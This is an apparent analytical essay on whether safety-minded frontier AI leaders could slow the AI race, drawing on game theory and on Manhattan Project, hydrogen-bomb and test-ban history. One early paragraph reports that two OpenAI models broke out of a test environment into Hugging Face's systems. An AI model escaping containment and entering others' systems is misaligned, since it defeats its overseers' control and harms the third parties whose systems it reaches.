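# How much room safety-minded leaders have in AI development races

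## What it means for a leader to have room to act

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The people who run these companies have warned for years about the technology they are building. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Pillay, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). In May 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building AI since then, and now do so faster.

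The usual explanation for why safety-minded leaders keep racing is that rivals leave them no choice. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement describing each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In early September Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment (making a system reliably do what its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* notes that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model three days before his warning and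 revealed two days after it that it had a stronger one.

A leader's latitude is the range of choices she could make and still keep the position and resources needed to carry them out. Any chief executive can order a year's halt, but if her board dismisses her within the week and her successor cancels the order, the halt was never within her latitude. We need this definition to judge whether the heads of these companies are trapped or just find it convenient to say they are. The interesting case is the safety-focused leader, who would accept a slower or more expensive course to lower the risk of serious harm, because we learn little about whether a leader could slow down if she doesn't want to.

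### Two tests

Political scientists debated a similar question long before AI companies existed. Many doubted that politicians' personal traits explained much, because circumstances seemed to explain most of what happened. Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, separated two questions that the doubters tended to merge. The first is whether someone else in the same post would have acted differently, and the second is whether a different act would have changed the outcome. Greenstein called these actor dispensability and action dispensability, but "actor test" and "action test" are easier to keep apart.

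Suppose a company head has a new model ready in March but holds it until June so that her staff can test it for longer. The actor test compares her with others who might have had her job. Greenstein suggested imagining how "other available actors" would have behaved in comparable circumstances, and the word "available" usefully restricts the comparison to people the board would really have appointed. The delay was due to her if the runner-up would have released the model in March, but not if every alternative would have waited too, perhaps because early testing had turned up something alarming.

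To apply the action test, suppose the front-runner delays her release by three months and a rival will reach the same capability in April. If her lead, meaning the time a rival needs to reach her present capability, is one month, the rival's release in April means her delay postpones the capability's arrival in the world by only one month. With a five-month lead, the same delay would postpone it by the full three. As long as nobody changes plans in response, the capability reaches the world later by the shorter of her delay and her lead.

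When a leader delays a release, a rival may hurry to take advantage, or may use the time to test his own model for longer. The delay may also help preserve her lead, because releasing a model can show rivals which approach works. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, the company's first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 showed everyone that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later.

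A leader's room to act also depends on the outcome in question. She can fail the action test on the pace of AI but still pass it on accidents at her own company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Rivals' launch schedules had no bearing on whether that prototype escaped. More care inside OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, even if it did nothing to slow the field.

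People who say "rivals leave us no choice" are usually claiming both that anyone in the leader's position would do the same and that doing otherwise would achieve nothing. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the other.

Greenstein added that a skilled actor can alter the circumstances that constrain her, so an observer who takes those circumstances as fixed will underrate what individuals do. He also warned that it is circular to conclude that a situation was open to change just because one person changed it. If one company slows down and survives, that doesn't show that its competitors could have done the same, because its head may have had a longer lead or more patient owners.

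### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals constrain a leader by drawing away the customers, money and researchers she needs. Customers leave the fastest. Arbel and Tokson cite industry commentators who say users treat models as interchangeable and switch based on cost and convenience, while the labs change places on the leaderboards from month to month. A lab that loses customers has less money for computing power, which makes its next model weaker and its next round of investment harder to raise. Researchers who want to work on the best systems may then leave too. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Pillay of "multiple instances" in which AI teams had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

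Competition for staff can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then took much more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, which is a reason to treat it with caution, but it is a fair example of Greenstein's idea of a leader who tries to change her circumstances instead of only working within them.

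The state has more instruments. It can take its business elsewhere or label a supplier unsafe, and some governments can legally order a company to supply them. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain government work on security grounds, after Anthropic declined to let the military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were meanwhile negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The case illustrates the action test, because whether the refusal changed what the military got depended on those two companies.

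Security law can push developers to move slower or faster. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a model after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. Political pressure in Washington has mostly been for speed. In an order to put AI into a variety of military systems, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause", because the Chinese won't.

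A leader is also constrained by her own organisation. Directors can dismiss her, shareholders usually choose the directors, investors decide whether to pay for the next data centre, and staff can leave. How much this limits her depends on who holds the votes. A founder with a controlling stake can stay in charge through a bad year, but a chief executive who depends on investors' confidence can lose her power, and those investors may have backed her because they want growth. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the document that precedes a public sale of shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) says the company was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders who buy because of such a figure will be hard to persuade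 of the need for restraint.

Staff sometimes press their companies for restraint. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's demands. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's signed the July statement on pacing, according to a rough count that thezvi reproduces. The count uses LinkedIn for the size of each company.

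The remedy depends on which of these pressures limits a leader. For example, an agreement among rivals would do little for a leader whose shareholders want growth, and loyal shareholders cannot protect a leader from a government order.

### Races that nobody wants

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) bases its diagnosis on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the original prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. The payoffs for two AI developers, A and B, might look like this, with A's payoff first in each cell. Higher numbers are better, and all the numbers are invented.

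| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Promising in advance to slow doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

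But the result depends on the payoffs. Suppose both leaders are safety-focused and value a joint slowdown at 5. Then A does better to slow if B slows (5 against 4), and she races only if she expects B to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The obstacle to a joint slowdown here is the leaders' doubt about each other, which reliable inspection could be enough to remove. Or suppose mutual racing is so dangerous that it is worth 0. Then A should slow even if B races, since 1 beats 0, provided that her slowing reduces the danger, which is the action test again. The result also varies in formal models of the AI race, which have more variables. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, summarises a preprint that derives four outcomes, including one in which both sides pause. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a factual claim about what the players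 want. The table also assumes that the players meet only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other's conduct.

Fear alone can produce a race through a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response. The United States invests in AI to avoid falling behind China, Chinese officials see a bid for dominance and invest in turn, and American officials take that as proof that they were right to worry. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create such a dilemma where none existed. Companies can provoke each other in a similar way. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, arguing that by racing to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to race.

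A leader can practise unilateral restraint, which means holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same, or conditional restraint, which means holding back only if rivals do or only while the leader's own lead lasts. Anthropic moved from unilateral towards conditional restraint in February 2026, when it dropped a promise never to train a model unless adequate safeguards were guaranteed in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Frontier Voices, a compilation of such statements). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, proposes a mix of the two. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, whatever its rivals did, but limits on the speed of progress would wait for agreement with other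 companies and, eventually, other governments.

The part offered unilaterally was also the part that slows development least. Even so, by the end of November Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, one of several delays at AI companies that year. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reproduces the announcement. The claim that "no lab can slow down alone" therefore can't apply to a delay of six weeks.

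People disagree about how much more room leaders could have. The July signatories and Bessent hold that any leader will race until something binds the others. Critics reply that leaders choose to race and then blame the structure of the race. Arbel and Tokson call the race a potential "convenient alibi" for labs that neglect safety, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei is very concerned, yet not concerned enough to delay selling shares. Axios reports a more telling complaint from the New York legislator Alex Bores, that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company may have honest objections to a particular bill, but a leader trapped in a race should want a rule that applies to every competitor, so fear of rivals does not explain well why a company would fight one.

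Others hold that caution by the front-runner is dangerous because it helps less careful rivals. Amodei takes this view of authoritarian states, and it is among his reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi would like him to say whether he would want a pause that bound every relevant party. His objection is about rivals only if he would. Otherwise, it rests on the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that it can be built safely. The worry about less careful rivals is not foolish, but almost any developer can raise it about the others at any point in a race. Its strength in a given case depends on how long the lead is and how much more reckless the pursuer would be. Outsiders can rarely see either while a race is still on, whereas historians of the atomic bomb have had records from both sides.

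## Scientists and presidents in the atomic race, 1939–1950

The United States was the only serious contender in the race to build the first atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon, and by the end of 1941 Roosevelt had made an American bomb a top priority. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in a 1982 New York Review of Books essay that Roosevelt acted on a "false fear" of what Hitler was doing. By late 1944 scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, were learning that Germany had no bomb. Some of them had joined only to build one before Hitler did.

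### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, because he hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account* describes his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when, as he remembered it, General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. In *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed on because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He resigned once he learned that they had given up long before, and left before Christmas.

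In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The authorities told him not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They also had a thick dossier portraying him as a spy, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement he helped found. His departure clearly passes the actor test, since nobody else in his position did the same. It fails the action test because Los Alamos had many other physicists, and his silence made them less likely to follow him.

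Dissenters at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago stayed and tried to persuade the government. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of senior advisers on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist James Franck then formed a committee to study the question, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's committee warned in its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, and that without international control an arms race was certain once the weapon was revealed. The group wanted a demonstration before any use on civilians. Four physicists advising the Interim Committee, including the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered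 that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard got even less of an answer. In July he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Harry Truman, president since April, not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after the terms were published in detail. Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Groves did not send it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Groves had meanwhile written to Winston Churchill's science adviser about Szilard, in a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945).

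Groves therefore had a good deal of discretion over what the president saw. A general who disliked Szilard less might have forwarded the petition in July. It probably would not have changed Truman's decision, since his senior advisers favoured using the bomb, but it might have changed his understanding of what he was deciding. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman thought beforehand that Hiroshima was a mainly military target, not a city full of civilians. If Wellerstein is right, Truman would have learned something he needed to know from a petition in which people who had worked on the bomb warned about the annihilation of cities.

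### The advice on the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, about when most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945, but it surprised nearly everyone in Washington. Several officials and physicists thought the United States should respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super.

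An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion heats deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse and release far more energy. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding it, so the only limit on the size of the explosion is what an aircraft or ship can carry. In 1949 nobody knew how to ignite the deuterium.

Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme. In a memorandum on 5 October, he urged the other commissioners to commit, if necessary, as much talent and money to the Super as the first atomic bomb had taken. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he credited this memorandum with starting the debate. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon lobbied for the same thing, as did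 Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

The AEC referred the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer whose technical judgments had almost always been final. The eight members who met on 29 and 30 October all opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. They objected that it could destroy hundreds of square miles at a time, which made it a weapon for killing civilians in vast numbers. Their opposition did not rest on doubts that it would work, since General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing it within five years at better than even. The members also recommended more work on fission weapons for the battlefield.

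They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant and four others wanted an unqualified, unilateral commitment never to build it. They argued that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that the United States could limit "the totality of war" by its example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in even stronger moral terms but proposed conditional restraint. The United States would invite other countries to pledge not to develop the Super, and it could probably detect from outside a country's borders any test that broke the pledge.

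The commissioners split three to two. On 9 November they sent Truman a *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which they told him that the decision was his. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised him not to develop the Super "at this time". Smyth added that a decision against it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. All five expected that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon in about the time the Americans would need, which was at least three years. They also noted that an all-out programme would need the support of scientists, who might withhold it if their leaders did not accept the policy behind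 it.

### What Congress and the military wanted

McMahon wanted a crash programme. In a 5,000-word letter to Truman, he pointed to a real weakness in the scientists' case by asking why they objected to the Super in particular if atomic bombs could do the same job. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles, so the existing stockpile might fall far short in retaliation. He thought an intensive effort could succeed by early 1952, and that if the Soviets got there first "catastrophe becomes all but certain". He also urged Truman to explain the danger to the United Nations and use public horror to push Stalin towards international control. According to Bundy, McMahon hinted privately to the White House at a nasty reaction in Congress if he did not get his programme.

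The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) asked for less. They wanted to find out whether the weapon was feasible, arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it would not prevent others from doing so. Truman came to share both views.

Truman had by then appointed a committee of three to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Its first meeting was so heated that Acheson then met with the other two separately. The people responsible for studying the question received little information. The military was slow to answer the AEC staff's questions about what the Super would be used for. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not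 see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint.

Truman wanted to act before newspaper stories forced him to. By 19 January, before the committee of three had reported, he had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense". On 31 January the three men brought him a two-page recommendation to go ahead. He did not read the supporting analysis. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and when all three nodded, he said, "We have no choice." He cut short Lilienthal's speech of regret, and the meeting was over in seven minutes.

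### Whether Truman had a choice

Only Truman could say no, and he was in a stronger position than most chief executives. His term ran until January 1953, and nobody could dismiss him for being cautious, short of impeachment. But Congress controlled the money for his other plans, and his critics were already asking who had "lost" China to the communists.

Schilling (1961), in *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, presents the decision as smaller than most accounts do, arguing that Truman took the smallest step that let everyone put off the harder questions. The wording of the orders supports him. Truman's letter to Lilienthal (1950), sent the day of the decision, asked the AEC only to assess feasibility and left the scale of the work for the AEC and the Department of Defense to settle. Truman told the public even less. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*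 (Truman, 1950) said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

But even the smallest step, a serious study of feasibility, meant making the weapon. Oppenheimer's committee had explained in October that nobody could establish whether a design would work without building and exploding it. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered at the same time, quotes the officials who drafted the recommendation asking whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". As a concession to Johnson, Acheson had removed a paragraph that would have explicitly deferred the decision on development. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

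If Schilling is right, the decision fails the actor test, because it came out of bargaining among officials and almost any president would have signed a paper that both Johnson and Lilienthal could accept. There is little reason to think Thomas Dewey, the Republican Truman beat in 1948, would have refused. Schilling's reading leaves the action test open, because a feasibility programme could in principle have stopped before the first full test. In early 1952, Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime science, argued for stopping. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test for that purpose.

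Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but had too few of them. Building on Fermi and Rabi's idea, he imagines the United States offering the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each side could have checked the ban from outside its rival's territory, and theoretical research could have continued. He says that no one presented such an option to Truman.

In its memorandum to Truman, the AEC said in a single sentence that two advisers, Fermi and Rabi, favoured renouncing the Super only if the Soviets pledged to do the same. In a separate list of technical premises, it said that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test. Truman thus had the main parts of a test ban in one document, but nobody had put them together and argued for the result. There is no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and they didn't press the idea themselves.

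Bundy thinks who was president mattered more. He believes a president who insisted on understanding the question himself would have asked for a better option than racing ahead or falling behind, and most of his more encouraging examples come from the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations. He served under Kennedy, so he is not a neutral judge of how the presidents compare. But his criticism of Truman doesn't depend on that comparison, because a president who decides in seven minutes on a two-page paper is unlikely to discover an option his staff left out.

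Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined how dangerous it would have been to wait, an argument he made at length in his book *The Advisors*. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he supposed that the United States had given up the Super in 1950 and that the Soviets had ignored its restraint. In August 1953 the Soviets would have tested the same bomb they actually did, a weapon of a few hundred kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. The Americans would have detected the test and begun a crash programme. The table gives York's dates for each side's first true superbomb, in which a small fission explosion ignites a very large fusion explosion.

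| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thinks the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a much better design existed and whose fallout may have given them clues to it. In his worst case, the two countries reach that design within a few months of each other. That would have made little difference to security, since it takes years to turn a prototype into a large stockpile and the United States had more production capacity. The United States would also have had many more atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one that it tested in November 1952.

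York's argument passes the action test on timing. With American restraint, the superbomb would have arrived about three years later, roughly the lead the United States turned out to have. The argument does not show that restraint would have prevented the weapon, which York considers much less likely than not. His best hope is that a delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors.

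York's dates also depend on hindsight. Truman's advisers believed the Soviets could move as fast as the Americans, so Truman could not have known that he had until 1955. Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have escaped severe political damage if the Soviets had appeared to pull ahead after an American renunciation. This is a serious objection to unilateral restraint, but it is also about domestic politics, and "we have no choice" means something different if Truman's constraint was the risk of a fight with Congress.

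Whether the hydrogen bomb could have been stopped altogether depended mostly on how Stalin would have responded to American restraint. Bundy found no evidence that Stalin hesitated, and Soviet scientists already knew such a bomb might be possible from their own work and from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on regardless. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb, also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated. Their view greatly weakens Oppenheimer and Conant's hope that the United States could lead by example, for which neither man ever gave solid reasons.

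This does less damage to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which didn't require Stalin to be trustworthy. If he refused the pledge, or took it and then tested a weapon, the United States would have found out and could have gone ahead with its own. McMahon objected that detecting a Soviet test would be little help if the United States was already far behind. York's dates suggest that it would not have been, particularly if theoretical work had continued. Stalin would probably have refused the offer, but the United States seems to have risked little by making it, and Truman would have learned from a refusal whether he was really in the position he thought he was in.

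### Oppenheimer's hearing

In November 1953, four years after Oppenheimer gave his advice, William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his letter to Truman, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The AEC, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and convened a board to hear the case in April 1954. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

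Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces part of Oppenheimer's cross-examination. He said the committee had made clear to the AEC that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer, then read him the line from the 1949 report that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that the report opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) collects the testimony. Fermi said he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born", and Dean, who had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the Super, called him a man of complete integrity. Teller said he would feel more secure if Oppenheimer were not consulted. The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and the AEC upheld the result four to one. The dissenting commissioner was Smyth, who had voted against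 the Super in 1949.

Oppenheimer's advice alone does not explain what happened to him. He had been close to communists before the war and had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. Rabi, who had called the Super an evil thing, succeeded him as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and kept the post throughout the affair. But anyone who advised the government after 1954 could read the opinion of the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, who dismissed the hydrogen bomb charge as irrelevant and then wrote that advisers on such matters must have a "genuine conviction" that the country needs "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower himself would have failed that test.

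## When leaders held back weapons, 1958–1972

In 1958 Eisenhower acted on his doubts about ever stronger weapons and stopped testing them, as he had wanted to do for years. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that accepting a halt could put the Russians "on the spot", since everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Strauss and senior Pentagon officials insisted that the United States needed tests to stay ahead. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a stalemate that lasted until 1958 because Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the AEC.

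Over the next 14 years American leaders considered giving up nuclear tests, missile defence, multiple warheads and germ weapons. They stopped testing in the atmosphere and renounced germ weapons, but went ahead with missile defence and multiple warheads. Comparing the four cases gives some idea of what a leader needs in order to say no to his own side.

### Eisenhower gets a second opinion

Part of Eisenhower's difficulty was that the people advising him on the value of nuclear tests also wanted to continue them. He gained another source of advice after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In response, he made James Killian, the president of MIT, his science adviser and set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. One of its members, the physicist Hans Bethe, led a study of whether the United States could safely stop testing. His group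 reported in March 1958 that by the end of the year the country should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon. It also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights would catch most cheating, though small underground explosions would be hard to detect. If Bethe's group was right, a halt would preserve an American lead, and Eisenhower could answer the Atomic Energy Commission's technical arguments for testing.

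At the end of March the Soviets announced a halt to their own nuclear tests, which put pressure on Washington to match it. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Strauss, who had just left the AEC, had come to protest. Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position was flawed because it offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

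Eisenhower's restraint was conditional, and other presidents might have tried it too. Adlai Stevenson, whom he beat in 1956, had strongly supported a test ban. The moratorium therefore fails the actor test if the comparison is Stevenson, though a president who thought like Strauss would surely have kept testing.

More expertise did not always help the case for restraint. American underground tests in the autumn of 1958 produced data suggesting that many more Soviet earthquakes could pass for explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, told Eisenhower in July 1959 that inspectors would have to investigate about 1,715 events a year to have a real chance of catching small tests. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had also worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, of about a million cubic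 metres for a ten-kiloton bomb. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". In fact the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that nobody established the error for several years.

He kept the moratorium going anyway. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but did not do so. In March 1960, against the advice of the AEC and the Defense Department, he was willing to accept another year without underground tests.

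Whether to resume nuclear testing dominated the new Kennedy administration's arms control discussions, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In the summer of 1961 a panel of scientists told Kennedy that there was no urgent need to test. The Joint Chiefs attacked the panel's report, and a crisis over Berlin was getting worse. In early August Kennedy said that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", and that the problem was opinion at the United Nations. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, removed that obstacle when he resumed testing first, on 1 September.

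After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked Stevenson, by then his ambassador to the United Nations. The weapons laboratories also wanted to resume tests in the atmosphere, which spread the most fallout, but Kennedy waited until April 1962. He evidently had a choice about those tests.

### What the Joint Chiefs charged for a treaty

Kennedy wanted a complete test ban, mainly to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The talks stalled over inspections. In early 1963 the United States asked for eight to ten a year on Soviet soil, Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, and the Soviets offered two or three. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. In July he accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space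 and under water, which the Americans had raised several times since 1959 and which did not require inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

The treaty still needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs could have defeated it by testifying against it. In April they had argued that the United States could achieve or keep superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". They liked a complete ban even less, and in the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, they repeated their view that a ban without adequate inspections, or without an exemption for tests too small to detect, would be incompatible with national security.

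Kennedy won them over with a side payment, something of value that a leader gives opponents to end their opposition. The Chiefs set four conditions, known as the safeguards, whose text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. These required the United States to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting other countries' tests. Carl Kaysen, who worked for Kennedy, called this a "high price". Burr and Montford report that the readiness to resume atmospheric tests alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

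On 10 September Kennedy put the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. The same day, a subcommittee under Senator John Stennis released a report that found serious military disadvantages in the treaty, but the Federation of American Scientists thought Dirksen's support counteracted it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

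It also helped that Kennedy committed the country before asking the generals to testify. Time's *Of Treaties and Togas* quotes the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, telling senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty beforehand and still saw "net disadvantages" for the military. He was willing to go along because negotiators had already initialled it.

The treaty did little to slow the development of weapons, because both sides moved their tests underground. It did much more to reduce fallout. The two superpowers had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before they signed, according to the National Security Archive (2013), and they carried out none afterwards. American health agencies have tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and exploded dozens more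 devices in the open air. The superpowers also let radioactive material from underground tests escape across their borders, and tacitly agreed not to publicise each other's leaks. The treaty therefore passes the action test on public health but largely fails it on the arms race.

### McNamara announces a system he opposes

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, spent years resisting an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming warheads. Eisenhower had refused to put an early version into production, as Time's *The ABM* recounts. McNamara thought a large system would be futile because the Soviets could overwhelm it with more warheads and decoys than it had interceptors.

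By late 1966 the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs wanted to start on Nike-X, a system that would give some protection to the whole country and extra protection to 25 cities, according to *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. They argued for it at a White House meeting in January 1967. Killian, whom Johnson also consulted, was not persuaded that the country needed even a limited system and called anything beyond it "extremely dangerous", according to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*. Johnson asked Congress for the money but put off construction while he tried to open talks with Moscow. Time's *Green Light for ABM* reported that autumn that he had tried for nearly a year without success.

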